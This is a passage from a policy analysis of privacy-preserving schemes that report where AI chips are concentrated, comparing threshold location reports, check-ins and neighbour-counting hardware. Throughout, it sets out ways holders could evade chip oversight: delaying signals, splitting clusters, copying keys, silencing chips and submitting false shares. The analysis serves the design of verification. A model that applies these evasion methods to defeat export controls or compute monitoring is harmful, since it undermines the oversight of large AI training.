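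If the building holds 2,400 chips, any 1,000 of their shares produce the key, which opens all 2,400 reports. The verifier learns that about 2,400 chips are within 100 km of, for example, a server in Kuala Lumpur, but not which building they are in or who holds them. If its list of declared data centres accounts for only 500 chips in that cell, it has a reason to send inspectors to look for a site that draws roughly 3 megawatts.

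The third building rents space to 40 unrelated companies with 64 chips each, or 2,560 in all. Together they pass the threshold, so the verifier reads the cell, although no company has a large cluster. This false alarm exposes the small holders the threshold was supposed to protect. The same thing would happen in Singapore, which is smaller than one cell, even if the companies were in separate buildings.

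STAR partly solves this, because each report can carry extra data that stays encrypted until the group passes the threshold. If the extra data included a code for the owner, the verifier would see 40 groups of 64 and could stop investigating, but it would already know where those groups were. Alternatively, shares could match only if both the cell and the owner were the same. The 40 tenants would then stay hidden, but so would a smuggler who registered 2,400 chips to three shell companies.

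### Chips that stop reporting

A holder with 2,400 chips could disconnect the building from the internet. The verifier would then receive no shares and could not tell the building from an empty cell.

The remedy is a compulsory check-in, a message that each chip must send regularly whether or not anyone can read its location. The first step of the design already serves as a check-in, because the maker sees which chips collected their tokens. If 2,400 registered chips stop collecting tokens, the maker knows their serial numbers and registered owner, but not where they are.

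The holder might let the check-ins through and block the shares. To prevent this, the verifier could return a receipt for every share, again signing the receipt without seeing its serial number, and the maker could ask for the receipt at the chip's next check-in. The maker would then know that a particular chip had delivered a report, but neither organisation could connect the chip with its cell.

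Chips in legitimate use miss check-ins too, so the maker would need to allow a grace period, for example seven days. Breakdowns would cause few of these missed check-ins, affecting about 11 chips a year at a site with 2,400.

Someone then has to act on the missing check-ins. An inspector could visit the registered address, or the chip could require regular check-ins to keep working. Petrie and colleagues argue that an expiring licence is the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely, because the owner could block any signal telling it to stop. Their earlier paper (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*) suggests an update about every three months, without which the chip would stop. At offline sites, staff could carry licences in by hand, but an inspector would have to check the location.

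### Missing shares, extra shares and wrong cells

The first design tolerates many missing shares if a site is far above the threshold. A site with 2,400 chips would still be readable if 1,400 of them failed to report. Near the threshold, ordinary faults can make a site unreadable. If 5 per cent of a site's 1,050 chips are offline on any given day, about 997 shares arrive on average, and the verifier could read the cell on only about two days in five. Giving each chip a week to deliver a single share would make up for short outages, but the verifier would learn about a new site later.

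Extra shares could cause a false alarm or let the verifier unlock a small group on purpose. The tokens guard against this Sybil attack because the maker issues only one set per device key per day, so 1,000 computers with copies of the same key would get one set between them. A single copied key would still defeat the design, as it defeats ordinary pings, unless the fingerprints proposed by Tee and Happel turn out to be reliable.

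The hardest problem is finding the right cell. With a limit of 1 millisecond, the B200 that Alpay and Alpay located would have found its cell, but their V100 would not, because no useful probe was close enough. IAPS gives the example of a chip in central Tokyo whose nearest landmark server is in Osaka. A signal takes 4.665 milliseconds each way, so the chip could be anywhere within 933 km of Osaka. That rules out China, but a cell that size would contain most of Japan's data centres.

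If a building with 1,600 chips is about halfway between two landmark servers, its count could also split by accident, with 800 chips counting towards each server. Chips could instead send a share for every server within range, which would prevent the accidental split but make false alarms more common. A holder could still split the count deliberately by delaying some replies so that different chips counted towards different servers.

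Cells could be smaller if each holder declared an address and the pings only confirmed the surrounding area. Chips whose holders declared honestly would then be counted in the right cell. But a holder with 2,400 chips in one hall could declare three addresses in the same city, with 800 chips at each, and the ping timing could not show that the declarations were false.

### Counting neighbours

The second design counts chips that are connected to each other. Pings cannot show whether two chips are in the same building, but the chips' own network can show that they are connected, and connection matters more for training a model.

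Mark Tehranipoor's product, in which servers ping their neighbours, is a simple version of this. The holder could easily cheat a count based on these pings by blocking them between two halves of a cluster while training data continued to flow. Counting works against a dishonest holder only if the chips cannot exchange data without being counted.

Petrie and colleagues propose hardware, called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), that could let AI chips report only when many are gathered together. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which could read, encrypt or block all data going in and out. The hardware would erase its keys if someone tried to open the enclosure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how such chips would form a cluster.

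1. The operator declares which chips will exchange data, listing each by its identity.
2. Each guarantee processor obtains the public keys of the chips it will send data to.
3. It creates a random session key, encrypts it with those public keys and sends it to those chips.
4. From then on it encrypts all outgoing data with the session key, so a chip that is not on the list receives only data it cannot read.

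An operator who listed only 900 of 2,400 chips would therefore end up with a working cluster of 900.

*Technical Options* gives two versions of the second step. In one, the processor asks an outside authority for the public keys, and the authority sees the cluster's configuration before any work starts. In the other, the processor looks them up in a table stored on site, and nobody outside learns anything. The illustrative design would use the table for clusters of up to 1,000 chips and the outside authority for larger ones. A cluster of 2,400 chips could not start until the verifier had confirmed that it knew the cluster's size and cell, while a cluster of 600 would start immediately and report nothing.

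The closest published idea is the maximum cluster size proposed in the 2024 paper by Petrie and colleagues. The chips in a cluster would all agree on its members and check that their total computing power was below a limit. Their average rate of communication with anything outside the cluster, measured over several days, would have to be very low, except for data such as backups that only the same cluster could decrypt. Clusters under the limit would be exempt from all other rules. The illustration keeps this exemption for small clusters but lets larger ones run if they report.

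*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of enforcing such a limit. Makers could assemble chips into fixed groups that cannot connect at high speed to any others, but operators would then struggle to replace broken chips. Alternatively, each chip could have an adjustable cap on the number of chips it may connect to, which only a trusted authority could raise. The adjustable cap suits a reporting rule, since the authority could raise it in return for the report. The paper also explains that network cards and switches cannot easily count the chips, because they receive information only about the devices directly connected to them.

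Encrypting all this traffic takes computing power. *Technical Options* estimates about 75 operations per byte. Nvidia's fast links between H100s carry up to 900 billion bytes per second, and an H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so the share of its capacity would be

900 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3 per cent.

A dedicated circuit could do this instead. The larger obstacle is that FlexHEG chips do not exist yet. Ansari classes software location checks as possible in the near term and FlexHEG as needing research and development. Ansari also cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to build this kind of hardware, which would then take another four years to spread widely. Replacing the network cards in existing servers might be quicker, according to *Technical Options*. Without new cards, the millions of chips already sold would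 not be counted.

### Splitting a cluster

The two designs fail in different ways. The table compares them in a few cases, with check-ins included in the first design and guarantee processors on all the chips in the second.

| Case | Daily reports | Neighbour counting |
|---|---|---|
| 600 chips on one network | Hidden | Hidden |
| 2,400 chips on one network | Revealed | Revealed |
| 40 tenants in one building, 64 chips each | False alarm | Hidden |
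| 2,400 chips in one building, on three separate networks of 800 | Revealed | Hidden |
| Three distant sites with 800 chips each | Hidden | Hidden |
| 2,400 chips cut off from the internet | Missing check-ins | Cannot start as one cluster |

Neighbour counting solves the problems of shared buildings and overly large cells because it doesn't depend on where the chips are. Daily reports catch a holder who divides one hall into several networks. Using both would leave the distant sites as the main gap.

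Preventing distant sites from training a model together would depend on the limit on outside traffic, which would have to be very strict. Ansari describes a proposal, on which BIS once asked for comments, to limit connections outside a group of chips to 1 GB per second. At that speed, a single connection could carry an update the size of DeepSeek-R1, about 670 GB, in 11 minutes. At 1 MB per second, it would take nearly eight days. Newer training methods exchange updates only occasionally, and Ansari reports that start-ups have used them to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are far smaller than DeepSeek-R1, but the methods are improving quickly.

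The second design also depends on every guarantee processor staying secure. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could pass averaged updates between clusters that are supposed to be separate. In the first design, a holder trying to hide 2,400 chips in one cell would have to silence or falsify at least 1,401 of them, and missing check-ins would expose the silent ones.

### Finding data centres and finding single chips

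A verifier looking for an undeclared data centre wants to know whether there are many chips where there should be few. This depends on the total, so a threshold system can detect it without identifying anyone who has only a few chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise suggests that inspectors concerned with large training runs could ignore data centres with only a few AI chips.

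Random sampling is a simpler way to look for the same thing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking the locations and owners of random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction, to verify that nobody has assembled large numbers of them into undeclared clusters. If a verifier checks a fraction f of all chips, the chance that it picks at least one chip from a group of k is

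1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If a register lists 5 million chips and the verifier checks 6,250 of them, f is 0.125 per cent. The chance of checking at least one chip is 95 per cent for a secret cluster of 2,400, 53 per cent for a group of 600, 8 per cent for a tenant with 64 and 1.5 per cent for a smuggler with a dozen. Sampling therefore acts as a soft threshold and needs no new cryptography. Repeated sampling weakens privacy, though. After 30 daily rounds, there is a 91 per cent chance that the verifier has checked at least one of the tenant's 64 chips. Under the first design, the tenant's location would stay hidden as long as the cell stayed below 1,000.

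Finding one diverted chip is a different task because it starts with the chip's identity, which the threshold system deliberately hides from the verifier. A dozen chips in Shenzhen would supply at most a dozen matching shares, too few to meet a threshold of 1,000. Under the Chip Security Act, as the CAIS Action Fund describes it, companies would notify the authorities of credible evidence of diversion, which a single chip could provide. The threshold would hide most such evidence.

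Check-ins would recover some of the lost information. If all the landmark servers are in permitted countries, a chip in Shenzhen cannot get a reply from any of them within 1 millisecond, so it finds no cell. At its next check-in, the chip could report this without giving its location. Petrie and colleagues describe a similar limited statement, in which a chip confirms only that it is in an allowable area. The maker would learn the serial number of any chip that could not confirm this, and could ask its registered owner to explain. Chips in permitted countries but more than 100 km from any server would also fail, so the rule would work only where there are enough servers.

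Random return requests would be a natural next step. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS pick chips by serial number and give their holders 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office, using an established carrier such as FedEx or DHL. BIS could also request chips that had failed their check-ins. The threshold would then keep honest holders' locations out of the system without helping to catch single chips, and other checks would deal with smuggling.

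Reporting only large concentrations would also miss some of the activity that people worry could happen in undeclared data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that someone could conduct forbidden research in a small secret data centre, then do the large training run in one that inspectors already monitor. It proposes reviewing the training done in monitored centres for signs of new methods, which counting chips would not reveal.

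### What a prototype would have to measure

A first trial could use eight servers with 64 chips and a threshold of 40, instead of 1,000 chips. This would test every step of the first design. The server collecting the reports could simulate the remaining chips, since Davidson and colleagues have already tested STAR with a million reports.

The most important measurement is how consistently chips in the same building find the same cell. If only 70 per cent of them do, a site needs more than 1,400 chips before the verifier can read its location. The test would have to cover cities with several landmark servers as well as places with one or none, because the results for the B200 and the V100 differed so much. It should also record how often compliant chips miss a check-in and for how long. Those figures would determine the length of the grace period and how many inspectors would be busy investigating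 innocent faults.

False alarms depend on how many chips are around each landmark server, which no experiment on 64 chips can show. Chip makers' sales records could give a rough answer. Most of the world's small holders may be in cells that always contain more than 1,000 chips.

Researchers could begin testing neighbour counting with ordinary servers and special network cards. They would compare the measured overhead of encryption with the 3 per cent estimate, time how long a large cluster takes to form, and check that staff can replace a broken chip without stopping the others. Petrie and colleagues reported in 2024 that a proof of concept was under way, using off-the-shelf parts that cost less than $5,000 per unit, though they did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. Researchers would also have to train a model across several clusters joined only by slow links, and find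 the link speed below which training becomes impractical. Ansari found no published analysis of that limit.

Both tests would need a team that tries to cheat, with its own budget and full control of the building. The team would try to delay signals, slow the chip's clock, copy keys and split clusters. The result worth publishing would be how much the team had to spend to keep 2,400 chips hidden for a month.

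## What would still be revealed, and who could change the rules?

A threshold of 1,000 chips would hide a university's two servers, but not an army's data centre or a cloud company's main site. A threshold's value to a holder also depends on what the verifier would learn without one. Under full reporting, the verifier learns the position of every chip, which is roughly what Fleet Intelligence collects today. Under country-level reporting, which Senator Warren has asked for, it learns only which country each chip is in.

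### Who loses what

A cloud company's rivals would like to know how many chips it has and where it is expanding. Its customers care more about whether others can learn which building handles their data. A chip's location doesn't identify the customer, but anyone who knows that a bank rents a whole hall can link the chips there to the bank. A government may not want anyone abroad to know that a site exists.

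Owners of a few chips contribute least to the dangers that worry lawmakers. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, warn that hardware monitoring meant for the largest developers could also be used to spy on people with legitimate uses for the same hardware. For example, if a start-up keeps its only server in the founder's house, locating the chip would reveal the founder's home address.

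| Holder | Full reporting reveals | Country-level reporting reveals | A threshold of 1,000 reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Position, size and growth of every site | Number of chips in each country | Region and size of its large sites |
| Its customers | The building, if someone can link them to particular chips | Almost nothing | The region, if the site is large |
| Government with a sensitive site | Position and size | Chips in its own country | Region and size, if the site is large |
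| Owner of a few chips | Position, possibly a home | The country, which the seller already knows | Nothing, unless neighbours take the area past 1,000 |

Honest holders give up the least privacy if chips report only their country. The seller and often an export licence already record where a chip is going, so a report that it is still there adds nothing. Country-level reporting would also catch a dozen chips in Shenzhen, which a threshold would miss, but it couldn't show whether 20,000 chips in Malaysia are in one data centre or spread across a thousand offices. The case for a threshold therefore depends on wanting to find undeclared data centres in countries where the chips are allowed. To combat smuggling into China, a government could improve both enforcement and privacy by asking only for the country.

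The CAIS Action Fund argues that location is a small thing to ask for, because operators already record every chip's power use and temperature, and power patterns could reveal when a company is training a model. But those readings normally go to the operator, and to Nvidia if the operator enrols in its service, whereas a location report would go to somebody who can block the company's next shipment.

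The group also says that under the Chip Security Act the location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem to report. But the version of the bill introduced in 2025 would have let the Commerce Department keep its own record of each chip's location and current user. It is not yet clear whether the final text will include that clause.

### What gets around the threshold

Under the daily reports described earlier, the verifier cannot read a small site's cell, but the operators of the landmark servers learn more. A chip finds its cell by exchanging messages with nearby servers, which can see the internet address each message comes from. If 600 messages arrive from one address every day, the server's operator can guess that about 600 chips are behind it. A proxy would hide the address, but the detour would distort the timing used to locate the chip. Small sites could instead all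 send 1,000 messages a day, adding dummy messages to reach that number, much as Apple's phones would have sent synthetic vouchers. The operator would then not know how many chips a site had, but would still know that there were some at that address.

A network address is often enough to identify an organisation. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* explains how the security firm Lava found 32 restricted chips through an Nvidia program that operators use to monitor their servers. Outsiders can often reach this program over the internet, sometimes without a password. Lava couldn't tell where the chips were, but it could name the company whose network they were on. None of the chips had reported a location, so a threshold on location reports would not have kept them hidden.

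Check-ins also show the maker when chips come online or go silent. If 512 chips from one order start checking in on a Monday, the maker knows the buyer has opened a site. If they all go silent for four days and then return, it may guess that the buyer has moved them. Check-ins don't depend on timing, so they can go through a proxy that hides the network address, and each chip could pick a random moment in the day. The maker would still see the dates and serial numbers, which it needs to notice missing chips.

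Counts can also identify a site. STAR, the secret-sharing system behind the daily reports, shows the verifier how many reports are in each group, even when the verifier can't read them. Suppose the verifier sees an unreadable group of 640 reports every day. A company then announces it has installed 256 chips in Oslo, and that week the group grows to 896. The verifier can conclude that the group comes from Oslo and follow its size from then on. If another customer installs 200 more chips there, the total reaches 1,096, which is above the threshold, and the cell becomes readable for everyone in it, including owners who added no chips.

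The same arithmetic works above the threshold. If a readable cell goes from 2,400 chips to 2,464 when a new holder arrives, that holder has 64. Rounding to the nearest 500 would hide this, since both totals become 2,500. But the exact count still has to be done first, either by an organisation the holders trust or in an enclave.

The system would reveal large sites by design. Hoefer warns that a tracking system could do more to broadcast sensitive locations than to protect them. A threshold would shorten the list of locations, but the list would be just as useful to a spy or saboteur looking for large sites. The extra risk is small for most commercial data centres, because they need power lines, cooling and building permits, and their owners often advertise them. It could be much greater for a military site, even if the verifier learned only that 3,000 chips were within 100 km of a certain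 server.

Neighbour counting, in which chips on one network report when there are more than 1,000 of them, would reveal to an outside authority when a developer was beginning a big job, because the authority would have to approve each large cluster before it could start work. An AI company might consider this timing more sensitive than the cluster's address.

### Ways the rule could change

American officials have often changed their limits on AI chips. Since January 2025 they have rescinded a limit of 1,700 H100s a year per buyer, withdrawn a draft limit of 1,000 chips and set a limit of 758 H100s for renting. In January 2026 the House voted 269 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would treat renting out a controlled chip as an export. According to a note to the podcast by Schneider, Patel and Nanos, *Jensen Out, MATCH Act In?*, the bill is meant to cover only clusters big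 enough for frontier training, and the Commerce Department would decide how big that is after consulting the industry.

Lowering the reporting threshold isn't necessarily an abuse, since better algorithms can justify it. But if a start-up bought 300 chips because its location would stay hidden, it would still lose that protection.

The government could also extend the rule to more types of chip. Tom's Hardware reports that some people have started adapting gaming processors for AI work as the authorities crack down on smuggling. That would be a reason to make gaming processors report as well, and the system would then cover chips in people's homes.

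Nvidia's tool has already become more precise and harder to refuse. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* first described it as optional software that could show which country a chip was in. Its inventory now lists coordinates, and Nvidia is making the tool compulsory for foreign neoclouds. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* adds that the company's limits on the types and quantities of chips it exports "will be adjusted over time".

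New consequences are the most likely change, because Representative Foster has already announced his plan for chips that must verify a licence before they connect. A chip that already must check in every day would need little more than a software change to stop working when it missed a check-in.

Lowering the threshold would also be easy. In the daily reports, the chip's software sets how many shares are needed to recover the key, so the maker could change the number with an update. Holders could refuse the update, but this would be hard if their chips needed a current licence to keep running, the same requirement that makes checks hard for smugglers to evade. The verifier could also get a lower threshold without any change to the chips. If the maker secretly gave it 400 extra tokens for one cell, it could submit 400 false shares and read the cell with only 600 real ones.

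### Apple's photo-matching plan

Apple's plan to detect known images of child abuse is the best-documented case of a company trying to persuade the public that a threshold would hold. Apple would have seen nothing until an account had 30 matching photos. Critics worried less about the number than about the list of images, because a government might force Apple to add political pictures to it.

Apple responded in August 2021 with a security review that assumed somebody might try this. The list would contain only images that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had submitted independently, so no single government could add one. The list, the threshold and the matching program would all be part of the signed operating system, which is the same for every user, so Apple couldn't secretly use a different list or a lower threshold for one person. Apple would publish the threshold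 and a fingerprint of the list, which users could compare with those on their phones, and outside auditors could check how Apple had compiled the list. Apple also argued, as quoted by 9to5Mac, that a government would have to coerce the employees who reviewed the matches.

Some of this responded to the criticism. ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* notes that the original plan relied on one American organisation for the list, and that Apple did not announce a threshold at first.

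Apple kept the right to change the threshold, but promised never to set it so low that an account had more than a one-in-a-trillion chance of being flagged by mistake. That promise protected people from false accusations but still allowed a much lower threshold. If Apple had relied on the error rate it measured instead of the more cautious one it assumed, a threshold of nine would have kept the promise even for an account with five million photos.

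Apple paused the plan and then dropped it in December 2022. In a letter to the Heat Initiative, a campaign group that wanted the plan back, Apple (2023) said it had concluded that scanning was "not practically possible to implement without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy" of its users. It said that scanning everyone's photos would give data thieves something new to exploit, that users could not be sure Apple hadn't reconfigured the tool to look for political or religious material, and that building it for one government could lead others to ask for their own versions. Pixel Envy's *Apple Issues Statement Ahead of Heat Initiative Launch* (2023) points out that Apple had earlier said it would refuse such demands.

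None of these reasons was a flaw in the secret sharing. Apple dropped a plan with stronger safeguards than anything now proposed for AI chips, largely because it no longer expected the rule to stay narrow. Apple wrote the letter to defend its decision to a critic, so it may have left out commercial reasons. AI chips are also an easier case than private photos, because a location report contains nothing a user has written or photographed, and export law already requires many buyers to declare where their chips are going. But Apple could abandon its plan, whereas a chipmaker that thought a compulsory system had gone too far could only lobby against it.

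### The Clipper Chip and the word "backdoor"

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* cites an older precedent, the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip gave users strong encryption, but the government kept the keys so that it could read their messages. Researchers found serious flaws, users distrusted the chip, and the government abandoned it. Nvidia argues that deliberate weaknesses in chips help hackers, who will look for them too.

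The CAIS Action Fund replies that location checks differ from the Clipper Chip in important ways. They need only a software update, whereas the Clipper Chip was new hardware. The location software cannot detect what a chip is computing, but the Clipper Chip was meant to let officials read private communications. The Clipper programme was also classified and used secret algorithms, while companies would run the location checks themselves and the reports to Congress would be unclassified.

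This is a good answer for pings, and mostly for the daily reports too. It doesn't work for neighbour counting, which needs new hardware. The guarantee processor in that design handles all the data going in and out of the chip. Even if it only counted neighbours, buyers would have to trust that nobody would ever give it another task.

The Chip Security Act specifies only that it should not be read as requiring kill switches, although the group also says that it forbids them. A chipmaker could still build one in, and a later law such as Foster's could require something close to one.

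Nvidia's statement also rejects the comparison with phones, arguing that features like "find my phone" are optional software the user controls, unlike a hardware backdoor. Fleet Intelligence fits that description for an American customer who chooses to install it. A foreign neocloud can still see what the software does, but must now accept it to remain a customer.

### Would foreign buyers trust a threshold set in Washington?

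China has already objected to location checks, although no American law yet requires them. On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip. According to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*, the regulator mentioned the lawmakers' call for tracking and cited unnamed American experts who said Nvidia's technology for locating and disabling chips was mature. Supporters of tracking had made a similar claim to reassure Congress. In May, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that Foster believed much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's chips. Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely.

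Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that a summons can come before a formal security review but is not itself a penalty. In 2023 the American memory maker Micron failed such a review within two months, and some Chinese companies had to remove its products. In Nvidia's case, the authorities had sent notices by August 2025 discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In November 2026, The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) reported that Nvidia was selling only small amounts of the more powerful H200 in China, where the government had been slow to approve purchases.

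It's hard to know how much of China's response is about tracking, because China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. A security scare encourages that whether or not the fear is sincere. A reporting threshold would probably not have changed the response, because the regulator objected to any ability to locate chips.

The more important buyers are in countries that Washington wants to keep supplying, and some people there also worry about sovereignty. In *'Kill switch'*, a column in India's Business Standard, Sharma (2026) argues that the telemetry in modern chips could become a way to shut them down from abroad, but acknowledges that there is no widely documented case of a chipmaker admitting that it remotely disabled chips over an export violation.

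A threshold offers such buyers less than it seems to. A foreign government's main computing centre would be above any plausible threshold, so the government would gain nothing from it. A small foreign company would benefit, but only as long as American officials did not lower it, and the company has no vote in American elections. Many buyers might accept the system anyway, because the alternative could be no chips. The CAIS Action Fund argues that without verification the United States would have to restrict sales to whole regions, which would push those countries towards Chinese suppliers. The risk of losing access is a good reason for buyers to tolerate location checks while chips are scarce, but they might switch once another supplier sold comparable chips.

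### What safeguards would cost

No safeguard can stop Congress from passing a new law. Safeguards can make a rule change visible or require the consent of someone outside Washington, but either kind makes enforcement somewhat harder.

Publishing the source code would let holders confirm that the software requires 1,000 shares and not 100. They would also need to know that their chips were running the published version, which they could check through attestation if the maker let them verify the firmware's fingerprint themselves. Smugglers could read the code too. That matters little for the reporting software, which shouldn't depend on secrecy, but more for the chip fingerprints that Tee and Happel propose, because they suggest keeping some fingerprinting programs in reserve. The maker could publish the reporting software and keep those programs secret, as long as they could not send locations.

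Fixing the threshold in hardware is a stronger promise because nobody could lower it in chips already sold. It also weakens enforcement the most. If the number of chips needed for a given ability halves every year, a threshold of 1,000 would have to fall to about 31 after five years to keep detecting concentrations with the same ability, but the old chips would still use 1,000. A compromise would be to fix only a minimum in hardware, such as 200, and let software set the threshold anywhere above it. Hardware limits wouldn't stop a verifier from submitting false shares, so someone would still need to monitor the maker's supply of tokens.

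Dividing control among several organisations protects holders only if no single government can give orders to all of them. The Clipper Chip's designers split each key between two agencies, but both belonged to the US government. The daily reports already involve a chipmaker, a randomness server and a verifier, and if all three were American, Congress could make them pool their data. Apple's rule of two countries is a better model. The randomness server could be in Switzerland, for example, and changing the threshold could require signatures from three of five organisations in different countries. This arrangement would be slower and could be blocked. A country whose companies profit from reselling chips could refuse to cooperate, and an outage at the Swiss server would stop every report. Requiring all five signatures would give each country a veto, while requiring only two would let a pair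 of close allies change the threshold.

An outside audit would weaken enforcement the least. Auditors could compare the number of tokens the maker issued with the number of chips that checked in, which would expose the trick with 400 false shares. They could also confirm that the landmark servers were deleting the addresses they received. But an audit finds a breach only after it has happened, and the auditors would see sensitive records. They would also have to be careful about what they published, since smugglers could use a list of regions with too few landmark servers to decide where to go.
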